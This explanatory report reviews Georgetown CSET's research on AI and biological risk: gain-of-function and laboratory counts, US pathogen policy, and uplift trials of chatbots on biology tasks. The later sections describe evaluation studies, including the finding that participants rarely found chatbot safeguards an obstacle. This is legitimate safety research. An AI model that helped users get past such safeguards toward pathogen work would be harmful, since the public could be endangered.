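# Georgetown CSET's research on AI, biological risk and biotechnology

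## What CSET is and the terms its biology reports use

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies how new technologies affect national and international security. Much of its work concerns artificial intelligence, computer chips and China, but since the early 2020s a small team has also written about whether AI makes biological weapons or laboratory accidents more likely, how governments should oversee research on dangerous pathogens, and what the United States needs to keep a strong biotechnology industry. This report examines what CSET has claimed in its work on biology, on what evidence, and how well the claims have held up as AI has improved.

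### The organisation and its biology team

Helen Toner, who helped found CSET in 2019, has led it since 2 September 2025, when she succeeded Dewey Murdick, at first on an interim basis (*Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). CSET's *Our Team* page now lists her as Executive Director. The change is recent, since a press notice of 22 April 2026 on CSET's *Helen Toner* page describes her as interim director.

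Toner put the staff at about 50 in a Fast Company interview, *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*. CSET's annual report for 2025 (CSET, 2026) describes the work of seven teams, including one on biotechnology. Biology was in the plan from the beginning, since the founding director, Jason Matheny, named biotechnology next to AI when he explained the phrase "emerging technologies" in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. It is not CSET's main focus, though. Toner's priorities for 2026, in the same annual report, don't mention biotechnology by name. They are the American and Chinese technology sectors, the use of AI in national security, a new tool for tracking scientific research, and the most advanced AI systems. The biotech team has its own plans, mostly for keeping American leadership in the field.

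CSET's *Bio-Risk* page lists three people. Steph Batalis, a research fellow, has a doctorate in biochemistry and molecular biology and previously worked on jobs and economic development in North Carolina's life-science industry, according to her CSET biography. Vikram Venkatram, a research analyst, has a master's degree in security studies and a minor in biology. His CSET biography also includes a lot of writing on AI legislation unrelated to biology. Katherine Quinn, a senior data scientist, trained as a physicist and worked in Congress as a science fellow, according to her CSET biography. The policy writing on biology now comes mainly from two people, with help from a data scientist.

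Two other people shaped the early work and have since left. Anna Puglisi, previously the US government's National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia, was CSET's Director of Biotechnology Programs by January 2022. A congressional commission on China published a short biography, *Anna B. Puglisi* (2023), when she testified before it. It describes her programme as covering research strengths, supply chains and China's efforts to acquire foreign technology, and does not mention AI misuse. She later advised the White House on biosecurity, according to the Bush School's *Anna Puglisi* page. Caroline Schuerger, a research fellow with a doctorate in molecular medicine, was first author of the early reports on laboratories and pathogen research. CSET's *Caroline Schuerger* page now lists her as an alumna, and her last report there is from May 2024.

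### What CSET published, and when

CSET publishes its findings in several formats, which should not all carry the same weight. An issue brief is a policy paper on one problem, and it usually ends with recommendations to government. CSET tends to call a paper a data brief when a dataset is at its core. A data snapshot is a shorter description or analysis drawn from CSET's own data. An explainer introduces a subject to newcomers. A formal comment answers a request for information, the notice in which a federal agency asks the public for advice before it writes or changes a policy. Staff also write blog posts, and op-eds for outside outlets.

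Readers can check a data brief by asking how CSET chose and counted the papers. An explainer can be no more reliable than the studies it draws on. A comment to a government agency has to fit the agency's questions, which leaves less room for evidence, and an op-ed has even less.

These are the main biology publications. Where CSET's listings show only the order and no date, the timing is approximate.

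- August 2022: CSET's map of institutions with Biosafety Level 3 laboratories, which work with dangerous pathogens under high containment.
- January 2023: a formal comment on the National Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Initiative, a federal programme.
- April 2023: CSET's report on how ready the United States is for the virus families that could cause a pandemic.
- Spring 2023: a report on weak points in the American vaccine supply.
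- June 2023: a blog post on language models in drug discovery, genetics and precision medicine.
- August 2023: *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, the team's largest study of risky pathogen research.
- November 2023: *Can Chatbots Help You Build a Bioweapon?*, an op-ed by Batalis in Foreign Policy.
- Late 2023: CSET's explainer on biological risk with and without AI, also by Batalis.
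- May 2024: *China and Medical AI*, on China's collection of biological data and its plans for using it.
- Mid-2024: CSET's paper on what chatbots and biological design tools mean for companies that sell DNA.
- Late 2024: a report on the pathways that lead to biological harm and the policies that could block them.
- December 2024: a formal comment to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the safety of chemical and biological AI models.
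- April 2025: a blog post on how biologists use AI in their published research.
- August 2025: a data snapshot on research funded by the National Institutes of Health, and a report on apprenticeships in drug manufacturing.
- December 2025: *Use all the tools of the trade* (2025), an essay on biosecurity by Batalis and Venkatram in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.
- February 2026: CSET's blog post on prize competitions and the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI.

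CSET's first biology reports are about laboratories, viruses and vaccines. AI becomes the main subject in the second half of 2023, around the time of President Biden's October executive order on AI, and remains so until the end of 2024. After that, the longer pieces turn to the bioeconomy (economic activity based on biological science and manufacturing, including medicines), while CSET continues to discuss AI and biological threats mostly in essays and press interviews.

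So CSET's fullest account of AI and biological harm is about two years old, which is a long time in AI. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026), from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, says that language models can give meaningful technical guidance across the whole process of engineering a pathogen. The dates make it possible to tell whether a claim Batalis made for CSET in 2023 was reasonable then but is wrong now, or was right for reasons that better models do not affect.

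### Pathogens, accidents and attacks

A pathogen is a living agent or virus that causes disease. A toxin is a poison that a living thing produces. Many pathogens spread from person to person, so a small release can grow, whereas a toxin harms the people it reaches but does not multiply. CSET's reports cover both and often use "biorisk" for the danger from either.

People often confuse biosafety, which concerns accidents such as a researcher infecting herself or a filter failing, with biosecurity, which concerns deliberate harm. The research group GovAI makes this distinction in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* and argues that the debate over AI has focused too much on deliberate misuse. GovAI describes laboratory accidents as frequent and usually minor, and attacks as rarer and often more severe. AI could lead to more accidents because more people, some of them in poorly equipped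 laboratories, will attempt more ambitious experiments.

CSET has worked on both biosafety and biosecurity. Its 2022 laboratory map is largely a biosafety project, and its work on DNA orders is biosecurity. A laboratory's containment level is a limited guide to its risk. In *Caroline Schuerger's Testimony Before the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense*, Schuerger pointed out that some high-containment laboratories do research on pathogens while others diagnose and treat patients.

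CSET calls a danger AI-agnostic if it exists whether or not anyone uses AI. Examples include a laboratory leak and an attack by someone who already has the training and material. A government that regulates only AI models does not reduce these risks.

### Chatbots, design tools and uplift

Two kinds of AI appear throughout the reports. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a large language model that answers questions in ordinary language. It is trained on enormous amounts of text, so it can explain a concept, summarise papers or help someone work out why an experiment failed. A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as protein structures or genetic sequences, and designs or predicts molecules, genes or other biological systems. It might design a protein that has never existed in nature. From 2024 CSET also used a wider term, AI-enabled biological tool, which includes models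 that predict or interpret biology without designing anything.

Chatbots and design tools raise different worries because they have tended to serve different people. CSET sorts possible users into the scientifically naive, who have little or no training in biology, and the scientifically knowledgeable, who understand the concepts and techniques. A chatbot might bring a naive user closer to competence. A design tool might let an expert do something new, but it is of little use to someone who cannot judge or build its designs.

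That split was clearer in 2023 than it is today. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a growing number of companies that offer biological design through ordinary web pages, and chatbots marketed as "AI scientists". If a chatbot can run the design tool for the user, the skill needed to operate that tool is a much weaker barrier to misuse than it was.

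Most of the argument about AI and biological risk depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as an internet search. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook, even if the transcript looks alarming. To measure uplift properly, researchers give one group the AI, give a similar group only the ordinary resources, and compare the results. The Atlantic Council reports that such trials have found significant gains for people with modest scientific backgrounds. Even in a good trial, doing better on a test task does not show that a person could cause harm.

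### From a file to a physical thing

A genetic sequence on a computer cannot infect anybody. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* that someone has to physically synthesise and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it does what the model predicted. Much of CSET's policy advice is based on the need for this physical step. If every digital design has to be made physically, a government can put barriers at that stage that work no matter which AI model produced the design.

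The argument is good but limited. It establishes that a physical step exists, but not how hard that step is. It also doesn't rule out concerns about chatbots, because advice on laboratory work helps with the physical step.

Companies sell made-to-order DNA. A customer sends a sequence as text, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Biologists rely on this every day for ordinary research. Synthesis screening is the set of checks that sellers make before they fill an order for DNA or its chemical relative, RNA. One check looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code that could contribute to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to cause harm. Another, customer screening, covers the buyer's identity and whether the buyer and their purpose are legitimate. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes how these checks began in the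 United States as voluntary industry practice and have since become a subject of executive and legislative action. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has warned that current screening tools could miss dangerous sequences newly designed by an AI model.

CSET favours layered safeguards, meaning several partial barriers at different steps, because no single check catches everything. A buyer who gets past one barrier may still fail at the next. The approach works best when the barriers have different weaknesses, so that one trick can't defeat them all.

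### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes an organism's genes to give it an ability, and loss-of-function research changes them to remove one. Biologists use "gain-of-function" for a wide range of work, much of it harmless, such as giving bacteria the ability to produce a medicine. In public debate, the term usually has the much narrower meaning of making a virus more dangerous. Loss-of-function work includes weakening a virus to make a vaccine. CSET credits gain- and loss-of-function research with advances in vaccines, genetics and gene therapy, but warns that some of the studies involve highly virulent pathogens that could spread widely if released accidentally or deliberately.

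Nobody keeps a register of that subset, which is a problem for policymakers. CSET looked for it in the Map of Science, its dataset of the world's published research, which sorts related papers into groups called research clusters. It used machine learning to find candidate papers, which experts then reviewed.

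## Measuring risky research and AI use from published papers

CSET cannot inspect laboratories or read their records, so its biology team counts published papers to find out who does a certain kind of research. For its 2025 study of AI in biology, the team used the Map of Science. For its studies of gain-of-function research and high-containment laboratories, it wrote its own searches of PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, and PubMed Central, an archive of full texts. The two methods are prone to different errors.

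### How the Map of Science works

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs the Map, which starts from the Merged Academic Corpus, CSET's private collection of records on more than 280 million scholarly articles. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus lists five sources, some commercial and some free. The same article often appears in several of them, so software compares titles, abstracts, reference lists and identifiers, and merges the records that match.

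CSET then scores every article for relevance to hundreds of subjects. Its software converts the article and the Wikipedia articles on a subject, such as virology, into numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how close they are. CSET identifies AI papers separately, because a paper can rely on AI and still be mainly about cancer. It trained a model on papers that authors and editors had already labelled as AI, then ran it on every paper since 2010 with an English title or abstract. ETO warns that the subject scores work well across many papers but are sometimes wrong about a single one.

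ETO then sorts the articles into nearly 92,000 research clusters, according to its *Documentation* for the Map. Articles share a cluster if they cite each other unusually often and have similar titles and abstracts. Nobody chooses the topics in advance, so a new line of research can show up as a cluster before it has a name. But a cluster sometimes reflects a shared language or a circle of colleagues more than a topic, and a person has to look at it to find out. A forecasting model also identifies the clusters, about 5% of the total, that it predicts will grow by at least 8% a year for the next three years.

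The publication data has gaps. Half of the articles have no abstract, so the software has little text to analyse for them. Coverage of Chinese journals is incomplete and has become worse since CSET lost access to some sources. The most recent two years are usually incomplete too. Anyone can browse the Map for free, but licences prevent CSET from releasing the underlying data, so outsiders cannot rerun the grouping. The version that CSET (2023) described had about 85,000 clusters and grouped papers by citations alone. CSET's data team has since added text similarity, as ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains, so a cluster in an older study may not exist in today's Map.

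### What biologists use AI for

In April 2025 CSET used the Map to find out how biologists use AI in published research. The team worked with experts at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that funds biomedical research, to choose ten subfields, including cell biology, neuroscience, cancer research, rare diseases and protein structure prediction. It used the subject and AI scores, with some extra keyword searches, to find more than 29,000 papers published since 2010. Software then extracted the tasks and methods named in their titles and abstracts.

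Those papers belonged to thousands of research clusters. The team prioritized clusters with a lot of AI research, relevant concepts and fast predicted growth, then narrowed them to about 100 through manual review.

The most common tasks throughout the period were classification (sorting data into groups), diagnosis, and segmentation (dividing an image into its parts), but the methods changed. Convolutional neural networks, a type of model that works well on images, were rare before 2015 and the most mentioned method afterwards. CSET concluded that biologists mostly use AI on problems they already had, and that much of the progress is incremental.

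This finding is believable and undramatic, which probably made it worth publishing after a year of headlines about Nobel Prizes and bioweapons. But the analysis can't measure misuse. None of the ten subfields is virology, and none covers pathogen design. The closest is protein structure prediction, which overlaps with the science behind biological design tools. Adding virology would be of limited help, because people planning an attack do not publish, and a method that appears in a dozen papers can matter more for security than one that appears in ten thousand.

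CSET selected the clusters partly for their high share of AI research, so they illustrate AI-heavy biology but cannot be used to estimate how much of biology uses AI. The data also end in 2024, and the last two years are probably incomplete, so the study describes laboratories before the current generation of AI models.

### The gain-of-function study

PubMed's subject tags do not reliably pick out gain-of-function research, so Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues trained software to recognise it for *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023). They adapted a definition from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government. An experiment counted if it changed how well a pathogen grows, how ill it makes its host, how it spreads, how it responds to its host's immunity, or how it resists drugs, vaccines and tests. The definition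 covered all pathogens, including those that nobody expects to cause a pandemic.

The team first narrowed PubMed's roughly 37 million records to 159,227 candidate papers. Each paper had to report original research, date from 2000 or later, and have a title, an abstract, and index tags for both an animal and a virus, infection or pathogen.

The team could not read every candidate paper, so it wrote 201 rough rules for guessing a paper's label. The phrase "human trial", for example, suggested that a paper was not gain-of-function research. Each rule was unreliable alone, but together they gave every paper a provisional label, and the team trained a neural network on those labels. (Schuerger and colleagues report over 900,000 labelled documents, far more than their pool of candidates, and do not explain the difference.) This process yielded about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022.

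CSET's experts then checked samples of the papers by hand. They all read the same 50 papers and agreed closely, scoring 0.85 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For 488 papers they also recorded the type of pathogen, the method, the use of animals and whether the work concerned vaccines.

Researchers at US institutions contributed to about 53% of the papers and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21%. Two-thirds of the papers involved more than one institution, and the most common international partnership was between the United States and China. About 29% of the papers reported both gain and loss of function. The table shows how these papers differed from those that reported only gain or only loss. The shares for the latter two groups are calculated from the study's other percentages.

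| | Gain only | Both | Loss only | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers | about 24% | 29% | about 47% | 100% |
| Concerned with vaccines | 13% | 15% | 35% | 24% |
| Used a technique that needs only basic equipment | 42% | 22% | 10% | 21% |

Schuerger and colleagues stress that loss-of-function studies outnumber gain-of-function studies by nearly two to one, and conclude that the riskier work is less common than the policy debate implies. But that ratio leaves out papers that reported both. With those included, about half of the papers involve some gain of function. These papers aren't necessarily dangerous, since a gain can be as modest as getting a microbe to infect mice so that scientists can test a drug.

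The bottom row of the table matters most for policy. About 21% of the papers, or 1,470 if the total is 7,000, used a technique that needs no gene editing and no made-to-order DNA. Government controls on only those technologies would not affect this work. Schuerger and colleagues overstate the finding when they describe these experiments as done "without access to gene editing technologies". A well-equipped laboratory may choose a simple method because it suits the question, so the figure doesn't measure how many scientists had no alternative.

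### How far to trust the numbers

The percentages are more reliable than the total. With 488 papers in the sample, a figure like 21% could be off by about four points in either direction, which is precise enough for most policy purposes. The total depends on the classifier. In one test it found about 80% of the papers that experts considered relevant, and in another only 58% of the papers it selected met the criteria. For comparison, a CSET classifier for papers on AI safety, which ETO's staff built on the same software platform, reached 73%.

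Schuerger and colleagues describe the 7,000 both as the number of papers the classifier flagged and as an estimate of how many papers meet their definition. It can't be both, because only 58% of the flagged papers meet the definition. If the classifier flagged 7,000 papers, about 4,100 of them are genuine, and adding the ones it missed brings the total to around 5,000. The 1,470 would fall to about 1,100. If the team had already corrected for errors, the original numbers need no adjustment. Either way, there are thousands of such papers, and no argument in the study depends on the exact count.

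The gaps in the data are harder to fix. The study covers only English-language papers, which probably inflates the American share. It also misses all secret work and any results that companies keep to themselves, as they often do to protect their intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites the consultancy Gryphon Scientific's estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens happens in the private sector.

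The counts depend even more on the definition used. *Discerning Dangerous Gain of Function*, by Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, found about 20,100 papers in PubMed with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Software and human reviewers narrowed these to 145 (under 1%) that appeared to describe dangerous work. More than 40% of the 145 were reviews or policy papers, so fewer than 90 reported experiments.

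The figures of 145 and 7,000 could both be right, because the two teams counted different things. The 20,100 include all the harmless uses of the phrase. CSET ignored the phrase and looked for experiments that changed a pathogen, whatever they were called. Godbold and colleagues also found that most research they would consider dangerous does not use the term, which supports CSET's decision to search by content. Nobody has published how many of CSET's 7,000 papers describe work dangerous enough to restrict, which is the number a regulator would most like to have.

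About a quarter of the papers in CSET's sample used pathogens for which US guidance recommends Biosafety Level 3, and fewer than 1% used pathogens at Level 4, the highest. Most used pathogens at Level 2, which covers moderate risks. These figures give only a rough idea of the laboratories involved, because they are based on the level recommended for each pathogen and the team could not confirm what kind of laboratory did the work.

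### The case against a uniform rule

Schuerger and colleagues argue from these results that governments should not regulate all gain-of-function research in the same way. One reason is that the risk varies greatly with the pathogen, the method and the animals, so a rule strict enough for the most dangerous experiments would be unreasonably strict for most others. Much of the work also serves public health, and the pathogens that appear most often in the data already make many people or farm animals ill.

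They also point out that gain- and loss-of-function research share methods and equipment, so a rule that restricts a technique will also restrict safer work, including weakening viruses for vaccines. This is a strong argument against regulating techniques but a weaker one against regulating results, because a rule could forbid making a pathogen more transmissible without naming a technique.

But that conflicts with another of their objections, that scientists often don't know what an experiment will do. Someone who deletes a gene to learn its purpose may find that the pathogen has become more virulent. A review before the experiment would have missed this. I think this is the study's best point. If surprises are common, advance review is less effective, but there is also more reason for caution with pathogens where a bad surprise would be a disaster.

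The team surveyed scientists about the debate, but only 14 people responded, a rate of about 4%, and five of them gave incomplete answers. Several respondents complained about vague definitions and uninformed regulators. Schuerger and colleagues infer that researchers may avoid speaking publicly for fear of losing funding, which is plausible, but 14 responses are too few to establish it.

### Finding high-containment laboratories

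A year earlier, CSET had used published papers to find laboratories rather than experiments. *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications* (Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi, 2022) explains why no complete list of Biosafety Level 3 laboratories exists, even for the United States. One federal programme registers laboratories that hold certain listed pathogens, and another covers federally funded institutions that work with modified DNA, but a laboratory can study a Level 3 pathogen without falling under either.

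The team searched about two million English-language articles from 2006 to 2021 for phrases such as "biosafety level 3". It then looked in each text for the institution whose laboratory had done the work and checked every result by hand. The team accepted that the search would miss many institutions so that the ones it identified would be correct.

It found 148 institutions in the United States and 69 in China, together about half of the world total. India came next with 18. The American institutions were a mix of universities, companies and federal centres, while the Chinese ones were mostly state laboratories, military hospitals and universities close to the government.

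These figures measure openness as well as capacity. US grant rules require scientists to publish, which raises the American count. Schuerger and colleagues suggest that secrecy, a preference for publishing in Russian and a decline in Russian science may explain why only four Russian institutions appear. Diagnostic laboratories, which are common in parts of Africa and Central Asia, seldom publish and so hardly appear. The results also depend on the search terms, which did not include "containment level 3", the phrase British scientists usually use. This may be why the list has only five UK institutions.

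The study is best read as a list of institutions that certainly had access to such a laboratory at some point. It can't give a country's total, and a short list isn't evidence that a country does little of this work. The US Government Accountability Office had counted more than 1,300 registered Level 3 laboratories in the United States, although one institution can house many of them.

### Viral families and "Disease X"

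"Disease X" is a name for a future epidemic whose cause is not yet known. Governments can't prepare directly for an unknown virus, so *Viral Families and Disease X* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023) proposed preparing for related viruses. It identified seven families of viruses with features that could lead to a pandemic and counted the research on them.

Those seven families accounted for 14% of research papers on viruses and 20% of clinical trials. CSET found that papers and trials peak after a major outbreak and fall once the emergency passes. It also found that papers on the seven families have levelled off while virus research as a whole has grown. It recommended that the government prioritize all seven for funding and trials.

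The rise and fall of interest is the more persuasive finding. Whether 14% is too little depends on what the other 86% covers, and much of that research concerns viruses that make people ill today. The recommendation also carries a risk that should be discussed alongside the gain-of-function study, because more research on the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic means more laboratories handling them.

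### What US policy has become since 2023

When CSET published its gain-of-function study, the main federal review process dated from 2017 and applied to research that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. It had replaced a funding pause that began in 2014 after an argument over experiments on bird flu. According to the Congressional Research Service, only the Department of Health and Human Services ever set up such a review. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect in May 2025.

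That same month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy. The executive order also covered the screening of DNA orders. The White House science office approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), more than a year later, on 20 July 2026.

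The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. To fall under the ban, an experiment must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, or recreating an extinct one. The experiment must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", a phrase that covers harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment.

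Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definition. If a project might meet it, their institution assesses the risks and benefits, and a single independent body reviews whether the project falls outside the ban. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists answered no. Anyone whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that violate the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

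Parts of the policy address CSET's objections from 2023. The ban depends on outcomes, so it covers simple techniques as well as gene editing and does not restrict methods that loss-of-function research also needs. The duty to stop and report deals with surprises that no advance review could catch. But the policy does much worse at giving the clear definition of the riskiest research that CSET also asked for, because two experts can easily disagree about what might have serious consequences for society.

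Even people who wanted stricter rules have complained about this. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to a Chinese-language article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist who reviewed CSET's 2023 study before publication, said in the same article that the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned publicly that shutting down the broad categories of research in the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to a University of Minnesota news service, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

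The policy is less strict about AI. Scientists may use federal money to build biological models and even to design new agents on a computer, unless the work involves a country or organisation that the government lists as a concern. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes making or modifying the agent. CSET also wants most of the safeguards at this step from digital design to physical agent. A group of federal agencies will monitor AI in biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding.

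Private research remains the main gap. Institutions that take federal money must report risky projects they fund in other ways, but the government can only encourage everyone else to follow the rules. According to the policy, a complete ban would need new legislation. So the policy often does not bind the companies missing from CSET's counts.

Little has changed yet for scientists with suspended projects. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects on hold until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The deadlines were 18 October and 17 November 2026, and it is unclear whether agencies met them. In September, 40 projects from 2025 were still on hold, according to 虎嗅网. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Holding them seems inconsistent with a policy aimed at the most dangerous research,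 and looks much like the overreach CSET warned about.

A separate proposal from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) would address the problem CSET had when it tried to count laboratories. Current NIH biosafety rules apply to work with modified or synthetic genetic material. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens that cause human disease (NIH summary, 2026). NIH-supported institutions would have to report every incident in a Level 3 or Level 4 laboratory, including possible exposures. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The draft would give the government information about accidents that no search of published papers can provide, but it would not create a national list of laboratories.

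## What chatbots add to biological risk

CSET's main account of chatbots and biological harm is Batalis's December 2023 explainer, *AI and Biorisk*. Batalis first asked what people could already do without AI, then what changes when they have it. The answer depends on the user and the tool, so Batalis paired each of CSET's two kinds of user with each of two kinds of AI. The table summarizes the results.

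| | Chatbot | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientifically naive user** | Finds and understands public information more easily, most likely about a known pathogen or toxin | Unlikely to get useful results, because the tools require scientific and programming knowledge |
| **Scientifically knowledgeable user** | Does routine work faster, with no real change in ability | Could design something more dangerous than what exists, or harder to detect |

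For each tool, Batalis considered the user's expertise, how new the threat is, and whether the user means harm. Chatbots learn from existing text, so Batalis expected them to be most useful for pathogens and toxins that scientists have already described, though they might also give someone ideas for modifying them. Even a researcher who means no harm can cause an accident by following bad advice.

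This division is useful because it ties each policy to the people it could reach. Batalis gives the example of rules attached to federal research grants, which would not affect a lone attacker who never applies for one. Its weakness is that it includes only two kinds of user. A biologist with a doctorate who has never worked with viruses knows a lot about some steps and little about others, and many of the people in later experiments were similarly in between.

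### The claims and the evidence in 2023

Batalis started from the fact that the basic science is public. American high-school students learn the principles of genetic engineering, workers in drug factories learn to grow living cells, and free videos teach much of the same material. A chatbot could save a beginner the trouble of finding these sources, choosing between them and understanding the jargon. Batalis thought it unclear whether a chatbot did this better than an internet search.

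An attacker would need more than information. Many public sources teach theory without practice, so Batalis expected a lack of hands-on skill to limit beginners. Experts would gain convenience, such as faster literature searches, but no new abilities.

Batalis also described two dangers that exist even if chatbots are bad at biology. People who had assumed they couldn't make a biological weapon might try because they believe a chatbot can help. And a user might have an accident because a chatbot left out a safety precaution or made up a procedure.

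The main chatbot study behind this work was a classroom exercise that Soice and colleagues published in June 2023. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics and got a list of candidate pathogens and a general account of how someone might obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure uplift, and nobody tested whether the answers would have worked. Batalis cited it only to show that chatbots can produce such information, which is all it could support. The rest of the argument was based on reasoning about how chatbots work and what information is already online.

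Batalis analyzed only the tools available in autumn 2023 and made no forecast. That limit soon mattered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models mostly scored below human experts on public biology tests in early 2023, then rapidly approached perfect scores on most of them.

### The first comparisons with an internet search

Within two months of the explainer, two studies added the missing comparison group. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, of the policy research organisation RAND, asked 36 people in small teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had a chatbot and the internet, and others had only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. But the chatbots' safeguards hindered some teams, so the result partly reflects refusals as well as a lack of knowledge.

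OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to its GPT-4 model as well as the internet. Graders marked their written answers out of 10. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Experts gained more than students, the opposite of what Batalis had expected, but differences this small could easily be chance.

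Both studies supported Batalis's caution, and "unclear" was still an accurate description of chatbots' effect on biological risk in early 2024. Studies of this size can miss a modest effect, so these two didn't rule one out.

### Knowledge tests

The models then improved quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Expert virologists score about 22% on average. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of them on questions in their own specialties.

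A model can score well on a test without a beginner being able to get the same answers out of it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) examined this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by giving novices eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between access to several 2025 chatbots and access to only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long computing task each under one of these two conditions.

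Novices with chatbots did better on seven of the eight sets, and their overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

The next table shows average scores on the virology test and on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has similar questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons.

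| | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5% | 10% |
| Novices with 2025 chatbots | 28% | 41% |
| Experts without AI | 22% | 31% |
| 2026 models on their own | 55–59% | 48–61% |

The first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues. In the bottom row, the virology scores come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which published them in September 2026 for three of its own models. The pathogen scores cover 13 models and come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

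The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and Anthropic uses an updated version of the virology test. The novices' scores come from just ten people, who knew when they had a chatbot. But the gap between the first two rows is too large to dismiss, and it largely answers the question Batalis left open. On written questions, chatbots now help beginners much more than an internet search does.

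The exception among the eight sets helps explain why. For that set, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the chatbots' advantage disappeared. Novices scored 58% without chatbots and 53% with them. The team suspects that participants who had the paper no longer needed to search for the information, only to read it. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it fits Batalis's description of a chatbot as a research assistant that does the searching for people.

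The information was already public, but that is less reassuring than it sounds, because novices with access to the whole internet scored 5% on the virology test. Public information can still be hard for a beginner to find, recognise or apply.

Zhang and colleagues also report that safeguards did little to stop anyone. They base this on the finding that 89.6% of the participants with chatbots gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards, which is weaker evidence than a direct test would provide.

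On most of the sets with available data, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices using chatbots. The novices missed some of the information the models could provide because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Those who deferred more to the chatbots tended to do better. So part of the remaining barrier is skill at using chatbots, which people can learn with practice.

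### Written plans and trained biologists

Writing a whole plan is harder than answering questions, because one bad step can ruin it. In 2025, Anthropic described trials in which people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, and another group also had Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one of these trials had 8 to 10 people in each group and used a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute lists no such trial for the six other developers it compared, including Google DeepMind and Meta.

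According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials showed a notable benefit, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. In an early round, though, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Anthropic's later trials are a better test of Batalis's claim that chatbots do not change what knowledgeable people can do. In trials reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would guarantee failure.

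The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these fatal errors, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six biologists with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two fatal errors. The model averaged 4.0 without a biologist, so the biologists added little or nothing to its performance on this task.

Ten biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal errors, more than the 5.6 in an earlier trial with the older Opus 4.5. The older model probably wasn't better. Groups this small give noisy results, the two groups contained different people, and the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

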